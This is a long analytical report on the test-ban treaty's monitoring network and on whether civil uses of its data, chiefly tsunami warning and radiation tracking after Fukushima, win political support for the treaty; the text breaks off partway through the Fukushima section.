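# Civil and scientific uses of nuclear test-ban monitoring data, and whether they win political support

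## The test-ban network, its data and the question of political support

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996 but has still not entered into force. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of sensors built to detect such explosions. Recordings from the network have also been used for tsunami warnings, tracking radioactive releases, searching for a lost submarine and a lost airliner, and much geophysical research. It is harder to determine whether these other uses also win the treaty political support.

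### A treaty nine ratifications short

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Parties must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their jurisdiction and must not help or encourage anyone else to carry one out. The ban covers explosions of any power in any environment, including underground, where the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had left testing legal.

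The CTBT has not entered into force because Article XIV requires all 44 states listed in Annex 2 to ratify it first, so any one of them can block it. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies (CTBTO, 2023). The negotiators compiled the list from states that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Thirty-five have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the other nine: the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

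Outside that group, membership is nearly universal. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counted 187 signatories and 178 ratifications at the end of 2025. The depositary notice in the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026) records that Tonga signed on 7 July 2026. Tonga then ratified, bringing the totals to 188 and 179, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*. This did not bring entry into force closer, because Tonga is not an Annex 2 state. In a joint text that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, supporting states regretted the lack of progress among the holdouts "for many years".

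States have nonetheless largely stopped testing. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. However, Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny.

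### Why the network runs anyway

Article IV requires the verification system to be able to do its job on the day the treaty enters into force. Stations in Antarctica or on mid-ocean islands take years to build and test, so the signatories had to start work before the last ratification. On 19 November 1996 they adopted a resolution that set up a Preparatory Commission, now generally called the CTBTO, with a Provisional Technical Secretariat as its staff. Every state that signs the treaty becomes a member, and all members share the costs on a scale adapted from the United Nations scale. The resolution also authorises the Commission to spend this money on operating the network "provisionally".

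The drafters can hardly have expected the provisional arrangement to last three decades, since Article XIV would have allowed the treaty to enter into force as early as September 1998. That arrangement has become the permanent one, but without on-site inspections. Under the treaty, any party can request an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of an Executive Council approve it. Until entry into force there is no Executive Council and no state has to admit inspectors, so the CTBTO can only hold practice inspections. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in its exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd.

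### What the stations record

The network is called the International Monitoring System (IMS). The plan provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Three of the network's four technologies record waves in rock, water and air, and the fourth detects radioactive material.

Seismic stations measure ground movements far too small for a person to feel. Fifty primary stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send data when the data centre in Vienna requests them. An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth's interior (body waves) and along its surface (surface waves), and analysts use the arrival times at several stations to work out where and when it happened. Telling an explosion from an earthquake is harder. An explosion pushes the rock outward on all sides, so the first movement at every station is away from the source, whereas a slipping fault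 pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Explosions also tend to produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with body waves of the same size. The Protocol to the treaty lists both criteria, along with depth. Many earthquakes start tens or hundreds of kilometres down, far below any depth at which a state could place a bomb, so analysts can rule out an explosion when an event is clearly that deep, but a shallow event could be either.

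Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough to monitor the world's oceans because of a layer of water called the deep sound channel. Sound travels faster in warmer water and under higher pressure. Near the surface, the water cools with depth, which slows sound. Further down, the temperature hardly changes but the pressure keeps rising, so sound speeds up again. In temperate and tropical seas, sound is slowest at a depth of roughly one kilometre, where it travels at about 1,480 metres per second. Sound waves bend towards slower water, so those that stray above or below this depth bend back towards it. The channel therefore traps sound that enters it at a shallow angle and keeps it away from the surface and the seabed, where it would lose energy. Trapped sound also spreads mainly sideways, so its intensity falls in proportion to distance instead of the square of distance. At a hundred times the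 range, it is about a hundred times weaker instead of ten thousand times weaker. Seawater absorbs little low-frequency sound, so even a modest explosion can be audible across an ocean, although islands and shallow banks can block the path.

Six of the eleven are hydrophone stations, which hang underwater microphones in or near the channel and send the signal ashore by cable. The other five, called T-phase stations, are seismometers on islands that pick up the vibration when underwater sound strikes the coast. They are cheaper but less sensitive.

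A hydrophone station uses sets of three underwater microphones, placed about two kilometres apart in a horizontal triangle, to work out the direction a sound came from. For two hydrophones a distance *d* apart, a sound from far away reaches one later than the other by *d* cos θ / *c*, where *c* is the speed of sound and θ is the angle between the incoming direction and the line joining the pair. With *d* at 2 kilometres and *c* at about 1.5 kilometres per second, a delay of 0.67 seconds gives an angle of 60 degrees. The sound could have come from either side of the line at that angle, and the third hydrophone, which sits off the line, shows which side is right. The resulting bearing does not give the distance, so locating the source takes a second station whose bearing crosses the first, or a comparison of arrival times.

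Infrasound is sound below about 20 hertz, too low for humans to hear. Infrasound stations record it as tiny changes in air pressure. Each station has several sensors spread over a kilometre or more, so the same timing method shows which direction the sound came from. Explosions in the atmosphere, volcanoes and meteors all produce infrasound. It can travel thousands of kilometres because air absorbs little of it and because winds and warm layers high in the atmosphere bend it back towards the ground. Those winds change with the season, so a station's range does too.

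Radionuclide stations draw large volumes of air through a filter and measure the radiation from the material it catches. A radionuclide is a radioactive form of an element, and the mix of radionuclides in a sample can show whether it came from a bomb, a reactor or a hospital. The treaty requires 40 of the 80 stations to measure radioactive xenon as well. Xenon is a noble gas that reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep out of an underground test even when all the solid debris stays trapped. Only radionuclide monitoring can show that an explosion was nuclear, but the material can take days or weeks to drift to a station. A detection also doesn't show where the material came from, so analysts use weather data to trace the air's path backwards, a technique called atmospheric transport modelling.

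CTBTO gives the state of construction at the end of 2025:

| Station type | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Work had not started on 13 of the missing 28. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories were also certified, which is why the CTBTO elsewhere counts 307 certified "facilities". A certified station has met the technical standard but may not be sending data today. All the hydroacoustic stations are certified, yet at the end of 2025 the northern cable of the station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, still needed a repair ship.

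All the data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. Software there issues a first automatic list of events after one hour and fuller lists after four and six hours, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. Analysts then publish a reviewed bulletin within two days. They do not give a verdict on any event, because the Protocol leaves the final judgement to the states.

### Who may use the data

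Each state needs the evidence to judge for itself, so the Protocol requires the IDC to give States Parties "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all IMS data, raw or processed. The regular data services are free. A small state without its own satellites or intelligence service gets the same recordings as a nuclear power.

Read literally, these clauses benefit nobody at present, because they apply to States Parties, meaning states for which the treaty is in force, and there are none. The founding resolution partly addresses this by making every signatory a paying member and having the Commission run the IDC provisionally, but none of its 22 paragraphs explicitly grants signatories the data. In practice the organisation does grant it, and CTBTO states that a State Signatory "has the right of full access to all monitoring data". In effect the Commission runs the system as the treaty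 prescribes, with signatories in the place of parties.

States that sign the test-ban treaty get full access to the monitoring data, whether or not they ratify. The United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, receive the same data as Fiji, the first state to ratify. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed and have no right to the data.

Member states have a right to the data, but to use them a state needs a secure account and, in practice, a National Data Centre, usually an office within its earthquake or radiation agency. Since 2022 the CTBTO has run a programme to equip states that lack a centre, and it reports that 17 have set up or revived one since then. Until they did, those states were paying members of the CTBTO but could barely use the data, its main product.

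Passing the data on to others is more restricted. Article II, paragraph 7, requires each party to treat as confidential whatever it receives "in confidence" from the organisation, and to use it only in connection with its rights and obligations under the treaty. Article IV makes each state responsible for using IMS data in line with that rule. On a strict reading, a government that published the raw feed, or gave it to its flood-defence agency, would breach the treaty.

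Two other paragraphs of Article IV support civil use, but only to a limited extent. Paragraph 10 provides that nothing in the treaty shall be read as "restricting the international exchange of data for scientific purposes", which removes an objection to sharing data but does not oblige anyone to share it. In paragraph 12 the parties undertake to exchange verification technologies as fully as possible, so that all can benefit from applying them "for peaceful purposes", but the paragraph does not mention data or disaster warning. Civil users have therefore needed separate arrangements. Tsunami centres receive data under agreements between their governments and the CTBTO, and researchers receive it under contracts with the CTBTO's virtual Data Exploitation Centre.

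Host states have a further claim to the data. The secretariat has authority over the IMS as a whole, but under Article IV, paragraph 17, the state responsible for each station owns and operates it. The Protocol allows the data to reach Vienna through the host's own data centre. A host therefore has its station's recordings whatever the CTBTO decides about release, and some auxiliary seismic stations belong to scientific networks that publish everything they record. Because hosts own their stations, the CTBTO also cannot force them to keep transmitting. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement or arrangement governing their stations, and 42 of these agreements and arrangements are in force.

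### The claim, and what would count as support

The CTBTO treats the benefits of membership as part of its political work. In the foreword to the annual report, Floyd calls making sure that each signatory "fully benefits from its membership" one of the organisation's most important pillars. The argument behind this is roughly that spin-off benefits win the treaty support at home, beyond the diplomats who already value it. Few governments expect ever to need proof of a nuclear test, and with fewer than a dozen tests in thirty years, dues that pay only for test detection look like insurance against a remote risk. Earthquakes, by contrast, happen every week. If the same dues also improve tsunami warnings and train national seismologists, then a weather service, a geological survey and a few universities have a reason to defend them when the finance ministry wants savings. Anyone designing a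 new monitoring body, such as one to check compliance with an agreement on AI, would want to know whether this argument is right.

The access rules limit how much political support the data can win. Access to the data can give a state a reason to sign the treaty, but little reason to ratify it, because signatories already have access. It also gives members little reason to pay their contributions, because under the founding resolution a member that has not paid in full within 365 days loses its vote but faces no other penalty.

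Governments can easily profess support, so their actions are better evidence of it. Four kinds of action leave a record: joining the treaty, transmitting data from stations on their territory, paying dues, and defending the organisation when someone challenges it. None of these shows a government's motive, so attributing one to a spin-off benefit requires further evidence, such as the government's own statement of its reasons or a decision that closely followed the benefit. The best evidence would be a comparison with states that enjoyed the same benefit and acted differently.

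Joining the treaty has to be split into signature and ratification, for the reason just given, and distinguished from transmitting data. China has not ratified, yet one of its infrasound stations was certified in 2025. A station may also fail to transmit even though its government is willing. The treaty makes hosts pay to run their auxiliary seismic stations, which CTBTO describes as a significant challenge for some developing countries. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay, and two Indonesian stations resumed operation in 2025. An interruption counts as a withdrawal of support only if the host could have transmitted and chose not to.

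Payment is the easiest of the four to measure, because each signatory either pays its assessed annual contribution in full and on time or does not. It is also the one now under pressure. The members froze the budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms, and by August 2026 funding problems were threatening the monitoring work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

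Defence is the hardest form of support to judge because so much of it is talk. Ministers and officials from nearly 60 countries spoke in favour of the treaty at a conference in New York in September 2025, and the European Union repeated its call for ratifications in Vienna the following August. Such statements require little effort. A government gives stronger evidence of support when it covers another's unpaid dues, or keeps sending data during a dispute with the organisation or its leading members.

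## Tsunami warning: sending test-ban data to national warning centres

On 26 December 2004 an earthquake of magnitude 9.1 off northern Sumatra set off a tsunami that killed an estimated 227,000 people in 14 countries, according to CTBTO's *Seismic shift*. The IMS was less than half built, but 78 of the roughly 130 stations then sending data to Vienna detected the earthquake within seconds to minutes (71 seismic, six hydroacoustic and one infrasound). These figures come from a CTBTO statement of January 2005, reissued as the United Nations' *International Data Centre of Preparatory Commission for CTBTO in Vienna Recorded Sumatra Earthquake Data* (2005).

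The IDC sent out its first automatic list containing the earthquake at about 03:00 UTC, two hours after the shock. By then the waves had wrecked the coast of northern Sumatra and were reaching Sri Lanka and Thailand. Two hours was the IDC's normal schedule. Its director at the time, Lassina Zerbo, explained in the IAEA Bulletin (2005), a magazine of the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the CTBTO looks for small signals and can take its time over them. A disaster centre, by contrast, looks for large earthquakes and has to react within minutes at any hour. The CTBTO also had no cover for technical failures outside business hours, and 26 December was a Sunday. Its analysts then had to work through the aftershocks, and their bulletins for 26 and 27 December list 1,137 events, compared with about 60 on a typical day.

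Even a faster list would not have shown how a fault had moved, which a warning centre needs to know, because the IDC had no automatic way to work this out. A tsunami starts when the seabed moves up or down and displaces the water above it. A fault that slips sideways moves little water, however large the earthquake. The IMS also had no instruments meant for measuring tsunamis.

National Data Centres that subscribed to the raw feed received recordings in near real time, including those in Indonesia and Thailand, two of the worst-hit countries. India, which had not signed the treaty, had no access. But National Data Centres exist to check for nuclear tests, and nobody around the Indian Ocean was responsible for turning seismic data into a tsunami alert and passing it to the coasts. The Pacific had such a system. Stations in Australia triggered an alert at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center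 in Hawaii that day, according to Australian Geographic's *On this day in history*. The waves took more than six hours to reach Somalia, so even the two-hour list could have helped there if anyone had been ready to act on it.

Two American researchers, Jeffrey Hanson and Roger Bowman, later found that IMS hydrophones near Diego Garcia and off Cape Leeuwin in Australia had recorded pressure changes from the tsunami itself (*Nuke test detectors might warn of tsunami*, 2005). Hydrophones record these changes only when the wave reaches them, so the data can help only coasts further along the wave's path.

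### The trial of 2005 and the mandate of 2006

On 4 March 2005, ten weeks after the disaster, the signatories held a special session and authorised a trial. They instructed the secretariat to find out which data would be useful to national authorities and to warning organisations recognised by UNESCO, and to run technical tests with them (CTBTO, 2005). UNESCO was involved because its Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC) had long coordinated tsunami warning in the Pacific. The IOC nominated the centre in Hawaii and another in Tokyo, which had agreed to cover the Indian Ocean until the region had a system of its own.

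Zerbo said the CTBTO could either forward the raw recordings or locate large earthquakes itself and send the results. In a proof of concept, the IDC had located an earthquake within twenty minutes, which Zerbo considered still too slow. Forwarding was easier because the CTBTO already did it for signatories, and the members eventually chose it. The CTBTO therefore supplies some of the data that others use to issue tsunami warnings, but does not issue warnings itself.

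The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning* (2005) describes several signatories' doubts about sharing the data, including one about confidentiality. The treaty requires the secretariat to make all data available to the states parties, and opponents of a wider release took this to mean that nobody else could have them. The United States and others replied that the treaty does not forbid giving data to other organisations. The CTBTO had done this only once, in 2002, when it released old seismic data to the International Seismological Centre in Britain, which was a smaller step than releasing current data.

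Some members also feared that the organisation, whose treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed, would drift into disaster warning and neglect its purpose. Others pointed out that the secretariat was officially only testing the system, and that a continuous service for outsiders would make the system look fully operational before the treaty had entered into force.

Brazil and Argentina raised the objection most relevant to political support. They feared that a continuous supply of data would remove one of the remaining reasons for the United States to ratify the treaty, which its Senate had rejected in 1999. Most other members were unpersuaded, and one Western diplomat called it "the wrong issue to play politics with". The United States has still not ratified, but the tsunami decision is unlikely to be the reason, because the country was already entitled to the data as a signatory.

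The members dealt with these objections by keeping the offer narrow. Data would go only to organisations that UNESCO recognised and only for humanitarian purposes. The secretariat would report on confidentiality, and the decision recorded the view that the contribution "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system. China and Israel, both usually cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the decision. Cost was a minor obstacle. The secretariat estimated in a paper that forwarding raw data from some stations would cost at least $250,000 a year, about a quarter of one per cent of the 2005 budget, not counting extra staff and hardware.

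Some observers in Vienna doubted that the decision would set a precedent for other civil uses. For tsunami warning, however, the members replaced the trial in November 2006 with a standing mandate to send continuous data from primary seismic, auxiliary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. According to CTBTO (2006), the organisations in the trial had confirmed that the data helped them identify earthquakes likely to cause tsunamis and warn faster. Less than a year later, on 12 September 2007, a magnitude 8.4 earthquake struck off Sumatra, and the Hawaii and Tokyo centres issued a watch for the whole Indian Ocean for the first time (UNESCO-IOC, *IOC Technical Series 77*).

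The secretariat saw at once that the mandate could improve its standing with member states. In a foreword to its magazine, it welcomed the tsunami mandate in the context of an expert meeting in Budapest that had discussed the need to "validate the Member States' investment" in the network (CTBTO, 2007). The argument that civil uses help to justify the cost of the IMS therefore dates from about the time of the first such use.

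### What each side agrees to

A warning centre that wants the data signs the CTBTO secretariat's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) and receives the data free of charge. Under the agreement, the CTBTO provides the data "as is" and takes no responsibility for their quality, quantity, reliability or timeliness. Verification always has priority, and supply depends on the CTBTO having the funds. The organisation also cautions that it does not have staff on duty around the clock.

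The centre accepts tighter obligations. It may use the data only for tsunami warning, may not pass them on and must keep them strictly confidential, even after the agreement ends. It may issue warnings based on them. Scientists need the CTBTO's written permission to publish tsunami research that includes the data in recognisable form. Either side can withdraw on three months' notice. The agreement lapses when the treaty enters into force, unless the states parties decide to continue it.

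To receive data from an auxiliary seismic station, a warning centre also needs the consent of the state that hosts it. Under the 2006 decision, the host state can approve release to all warning centres in advance or decide each request itself. If it decides each request, the centre sends the host government a formal letter, for which the secretariat supplies a template. A country can therefore sign a tsunami agreement and still lack data from a neighbour's auxiliary station.

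UNESCO decides which organisations count as tsunami warning centres and keeps a list of those it has approved, so the CTBTO does not have to judge which agency in a country is competent to warn the public. If UNESCO withdraws its approval of a centre, the data agreement ends immediately. In Indonesia's case, UNESCO approved the arrangement in early June 2008, and the proposal then went to the CTBTO's members for approval at their session later that month (CTBTO, 2008). At that point, five centres in Japan, Hawaii, Australia and Malaysia were receiving data from 30 stations.

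The two organisations formalised their cooperation on 3 February 2010 in CTBTO's *Agreement between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2010). The agreement added less to the supply of data than its later reputation suggests, because data had already been flowing for nearly five years. It provides for regular consultation, non-voting seats at each other's meetings and joint training where courses overlap. Each side pays its own costs. One clause commits both to seeking "appropriate international visibility" for their part in tsunami warning, so publicity was one of their aims.

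### From the station to the coast

After an earthquake, the nearest seismometers first record the fast body waves. Each station sends its recording to the IDC in Vienna over satellite, cellular, internet and land links. Computers there forward it automatically to the warning centre, usually through an encrypted internet connection, without waiting for an analyst or an event list. The centre combines the recording with those from other networks, estimates the earthquake's location, depth and size, and decides whether a tsunami is likely. If so, it alerts the national authorities, who tell people on the coast to leave. Regional centres such as the one in Hawaii send their assessment to other countries' centres, and each country decides on its own public alert.

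CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning* reports that 164 stations are involved, nearly all the certified seismic and hydroacoustic stations. Each warning centre chooses which stations it wants, and distant ones are of little use for a quick first warning.

The CTBTO reports that its communications network achieved 96.6 per cent availability in 2025, below the 99.5 per cent target it sets its contractor. On average, a link was down for about 12 days of the year, while the target would have allowed less than two. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations, and calculates availability at 99.6 per cent when it excludes those sites. The adjusted figure is a reasonable measure of the contractor's performance, but a warning centre loses data during an outage whatever the cause.

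Stations also break down. Apart from the two revived in 2025, Indonesia's auxiliary stations still needed work in 2026, so the country with perhaps the strongest reason to value the network was not getting full use of the stations on its own soil. However, the secretariat repaired the broken hydrophone cable at Diego Garcia that year, giving the IMS full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired* (2026).

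Warning centres also have failures. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's (2026) notices for March 2026 include a router fault and a 12-hour shutdown to restore mains power. Having several independent data routes, and more than one centre able to act on the data, gives better protection than any single reliable link. The IMS adds to this protection even where it is not the fastest source.

### What three minutes are worth

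The CTBTO says its data are more reliable than those from "some other sources" and arrive up to three minutes sooner. How much this helps depends on how far the coast is from where the tsunami starts.

A tsunami's wavelength, often 100 kilometres or more, is much greater than the depth of the ocean, so the whole column of water moves as the wave passes. The speed of such a wave depends only on the depth:

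*v* = √(*g* × *h*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and *h* is the depth of the water. At 4,000 metres the speed is √39,240, or about 198 metres per second (713 kilometres per hour). The wave covers about 36 kilometres in three minutes and 200 kilometres in just under 17 minutes.

If a centre needs nine minutes to issue a warning and the message takes another five to reach people, they hear it 14 minutes after the earthquake. Saving three minutes cuts this to 11. The table shows how long they then have before the wave arrives, assuming the water is 4,000 metres deep all the way.

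| Distance to coast | Wave arrives after | Time left, warned at 14 min | Time left, warned at 11 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 4 min | none | none |
| 200 km | 17 min | 3 min | 6 min |
| 500 km | 42 min | 28 min | 31 min |
| 2,000 km | 168 min | 154 min | 157 min |

At 200 kilometres, the three-minute gain doubles the time for escape to six minutes. Someone walking briskly can then cover about 500 metres instead of 250, and on many coasts people need that extra distance to get from the beach to higher ground. At 50 kilometres, the warning comes too late even with the gain, and people have to take the shaking as the signal to run. At 2,000 kilometres, three minutes hardly matter. Tsunamis slow down in shallow water, to about 113 kilometres per hour at a depth of 100 metres, so they arrive somewhat later than calculated here, but the pattern is the same. A three-minute lead is valuable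 on a fairly narrow band of coast, a few hundred kilometres from the source.

### How far the evidence supports the claim

IMS data arrive earlier than data from other networks mainly when an IMS seismometer is closer to the earthquake. The first waves travel at roughly 8 kilometres per second in the rock just below the Earth's crust, so a gain of three minutes requires a station some 1,400 kilometres nearer than the next best. Routing the data through Vienna takes up a little of that time. Such a gain is plausible in a remote stretch of ocean with few instruments, but impossible near a coast that a country has covered with its own. Since 2004 Indonesia has built a system that can issue a warning within five minutes, using about 300 measuring stations, compared with the six planned for the country under the IMS.

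The best measurements come from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which has an agreement with the CTBTO and took part in the original trial. Three of its scientists calculated how soon the first waves from an earthquake anywhere in the world would reach the centre's stations (Sardina, Koyanagi and Weinstein, 2020, *Baseline Assessment of the Importance of Contributions from Regional Seismic Networks*). They started with the Global Seismic Network, whose stations worldwide provide open data, then added the regional networks that also supply the centre. This made detection more than three minutes earlier for Hawaii, South America, Australia, the island arc that includes Sumatra, and several other areas. Over five years of adding stations, the centre's median response time fell to under six minutes.

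Sardina and colleagues measured gains of three minutes, but these came from regional networks, and their calculation does not isolate the contribution of the IMS. The same method could easily do so by comparing detection times computed with every station the centre now receives against times computed without the IMS data that it cannot get another way. The CTBTO publishes its figure of "up to three minutes" without such a calculation and without the average, which would be more useful to a government than the maximum.

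Overlap between the networks reduces the likely benefit of International Monitoring System (IMS) data. Many host states publish their stations' recordings, so a warning centre could get those without any agreement. The trial's favourable verdict dates from 2006, before the Hawaii centre had added many of its regional stations. The IMS has probably become less important to that centre's speed since then, though it may still matter a good deal to a country with few instruments and poor connections to its neighbours.

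One technical advantage of the test-ban network is that some of its seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. An array gives the direction of a signal from small differences in arrival time across it, and can also give a rough distance. One array can therefore suggest a location before the seismic waves reach other stations. Zerbo noted in 2005 that tsunami centres did not use these methods, and a centre that treats an array as an ordinary station gets little of the benefit.

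When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning about three minutes later, using its own dense network. IMS data therefore cannot have made that warning three minutes faster. The CTBTO claims only that its stations contributed to rapid alerts for Japan's neighbours and the wider Pacific. This is likely, since the warning centres were receiving the data, but it does not establish that the alerts would have been later or worse without them. The claim still had a political effect. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, told a CTBTO conference that year that the treaty was saving lives even before it entered into force, and cited the data sent after the earthquake.

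Japan's first warning came in time but underestimated the waves, because the agency initially put the magnitude at 7.9. Warning centres also initially underestimated the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east, at 23:24 UTC on 29 July 2025. The local centre issued a warning at 23:30 based on a magnitude of 7.0, according to its timeline, *Tsunami 30.07.2025 Kamchatka* (2025). All its messages had arrived by 23:38, at least 24 minutes before instruments registered the first waves at 00:02. The Hawaii centre sent its first threat message ten minutes after the earthquake, according to UNESCO-IOC's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025). It assumed a magnitude of 8.0 and a depth of 74 kilometres instead of 35, and warned of a threat only to coasts in Russia and Japan within 300 kilometres of the earthquake. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 releases about 16 times as much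 energy as one of 8.0.

WMO's *Earthquake off Russian coast prompts tsunami warnings and mass evacuations in Pacific* (2025) reports that later warnings led to the evacuation of millions of people around the Pacific. By then the centres had better evidence than seismograms, because pressure sensors on the deep seabed, linked to buoys, had measured the wave itself. The Hawaii centre used five of these sensors for its final estimate of the source, according to the National Weather Service. The sensor nearest the earthquake recorded a wave of 0.9 metres, the second largest that such instruments have ever measured.

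Russia, Japan and the United States all have tsunami agreements with the CTBTO, so IMS data were available to the centres concerned. A timeline of warnings cannot show whether the data made any difference. Both earthquakes do show that a fast first estimate of magnitude can be badly wrong. In 2025, a warning issued three minutes earlier with the same magnitude estimate would have helped slightly on the coast of Kamchatka and hardly at all elsewhere.

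Hydrophones might help analysts estimate the size of a tsunami. When a long fault breaks, the rupture runs along it for minutes and sends sound into the sea, so the bearing measured at a hydrophone station gradually changes. An analyst can use this change and the duration of the sound to estimate how much of the fault has broken, which is a good guide to the tsunami's size. Sound in water is slower than a seismic wave but seven times faster than a tsunami. From northern Sumatra to Diego Garcia, about 2,900 kilometres, sound takes some 33 minutes and a tsunami about four hours. A warning based on the sound would come too late for Sumatra but early enough for Africa. The CTBTO says researchers are still exploring this use, so the hydroacoustic data that warning centres receive are mostly of potential value for now.

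### Tsunamis without a large earthquake

About 13 per cent of confirmed tsunamis have causes other than earthquakes, such as volcanoes and landslides, according to World Tsunami Awareness Day (2025). Warning centres find these harder to detect because their procedures start with an earthquake's location and magnitude, and a landslide may produce only a weak seismic signal.

On 15 January 2022 the South Pacific volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai exploded and sent a pressure wave around the world at more than 300 metres per second. As it crossed the oceans, it pushed on the surface and raised waves. An ordinary tsunami travels at 198 metres per second in 4,000 metres of water, so these waves reached distant coasts much earlier than the usual calculation predicts. The seismic signal was far too small to suggest an ocean-wide tsunami. According to UNESCO-IOC, the working group responsible for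 Pacific warnings afterwards had to draw up interim guidelines for the volcano.

Infrasound stations are built to record this kind of pressure wave, and no other worldwide infrasound network matches the CTBTO's, which has 54 certified stations. In *The 15th anniversary of the “Tsunami Agreement” between UNESCO and CTBTO*, Necmioglu, Aliaga and two colleagues on UNESCO's tsunami staff argue that the eruption demonstrated the value of infrasound and that the data can help a centre judge whether a restless volcano might cause a tsunami. They also argue that national agencies should be able to receive infrasound data, because the 2010 agreement refers to all IMS waveform data.

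That reading is generous, because the 2010 text only commits the two organisations to discuss possible ways of transmitting "seismic and other waveform data". The 2006 decision that authorises the supply of data covers seismic and hydroacoustic stations, and so does the standard contract. Peru's agreement of December 2025 still provides for seismic and hydroacoustic data, according to CTBTO (2025). A signatory can get infrasound data through its National Data Centre, and Necmioglu and colleagues note that in most countries the same agency runs both this centre and the tsunami centre. Where separate agencies run them, the tsunami centre does not receive infrasound, the IMS data most relevant to an eruption like Tonga's. The members could fix this by amending the 2006 decision.

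### Who has signed

By February 2010 the CTBTO was sending data to centres in six countries, according to CTBTO (2010). CTBTO (2022) reports that it had 19 agreements with 18 countries by June 2022. Cuba signed in September 2025 and Peru that December, which brought the total to 23 centres in 22 states. Peru is still the latest on the CTBTO's list, and Viet Nam, which was preparing to sign in 2025, is not yet on it. In July 2026 Thailand's deputy prime minister and Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, discussed a plan to make Thailand a regional hub for disaster warning data, according to the Office of Atoms for Peace's *MHESI and CTBTO Strengthen Partnership to Advance Thailand as a Regional Hub* (2026).

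The twenty-two countries with agreements are a small share of the 187 states that had signed the treaty by the end of 2025, although many of the others have no coast or little tsunami risk. Some exposed countries, including New Zealand and Mexico, have no agreement. They may still use the data, because any signatory can receive the full feed through its National Data Centre. Zerbo thought in 2005 that some IMS data were probably reaching warning systems this way before any agreement existed. An agreement supplies the data directly to a warning centre and settles the centre's right to use them. This may add little for a country whose tsunami centre and National Data Centre share an office.

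Necmioglu and colleagues see a political advantage in having one agency use IMS data for both tsunami warning and the treaty. Such an agency has an additional reason to want the network maintained, which they regard as a basis for sustaining the IMS in the long term. This is plausible, and it is the kind of domestic support that the CTBTO hopes civil uses will create. The effect is strongest if the agency would miss the data, but how much the data add to tsunami warning is still an open question.

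Another weakness of tsunami warning as an inducement to join the treaty is that non-members get much of the benefit. The standard agreement keeps the recordings confidential but lets centres issue warnings based on them, and centres share warnings with every country at risk. Australia, Indonesia and India provide the regional service for 28 states around the Indian Ocean. Australia and Indonesia receive IMS data, while India is still outside the treaty. Withholding a tsunami warning from a non-member would be indefensible, but sharing warnings means that a government deciding whether to sign can expect them either way, and gains only the raw data and the training to use them. These may still matter to a state that wants to run its own centre. Thailand was receiving data years before it ratified in 2018, and Cuba joined the treaty in 2021, more than four years before its tsunami agreement.

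## Fukushima 2011: tracking a reactor accident's radioactive release

The earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011 also led to the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl in 1986. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, the tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power plant, on the coast some 230 kilometres north-east of Tokyo, and cut its electricity supply. Cooling failed in the three reactors that had been running, their fuel melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. Radioactive gas and dust spread around the northern hemisphere, and every CTBTO radionuclide station working there recorded some of it. The CTBTO's mandate to share data with tsunami centres did not cover radionuclide readings.

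### How a station measures radioactive air

Most radionuclide stations trap airborne dust on filters. *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, by CTBTO staff members Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou (2011), describes a three-day cycle. On the first day, a pump draws 900 to 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter. The filter is then left for a day while natural radioactivity, mostly from the decay of radon gas, dies away. On the third day, a germanium detector counts the gamma rays from the filter. Each radionuclide emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a peak at 364.5 kiloelectronvolts indicates iodine-131 and one at 661.7 indicates caesium-137, and the size of each peak gives the amount.

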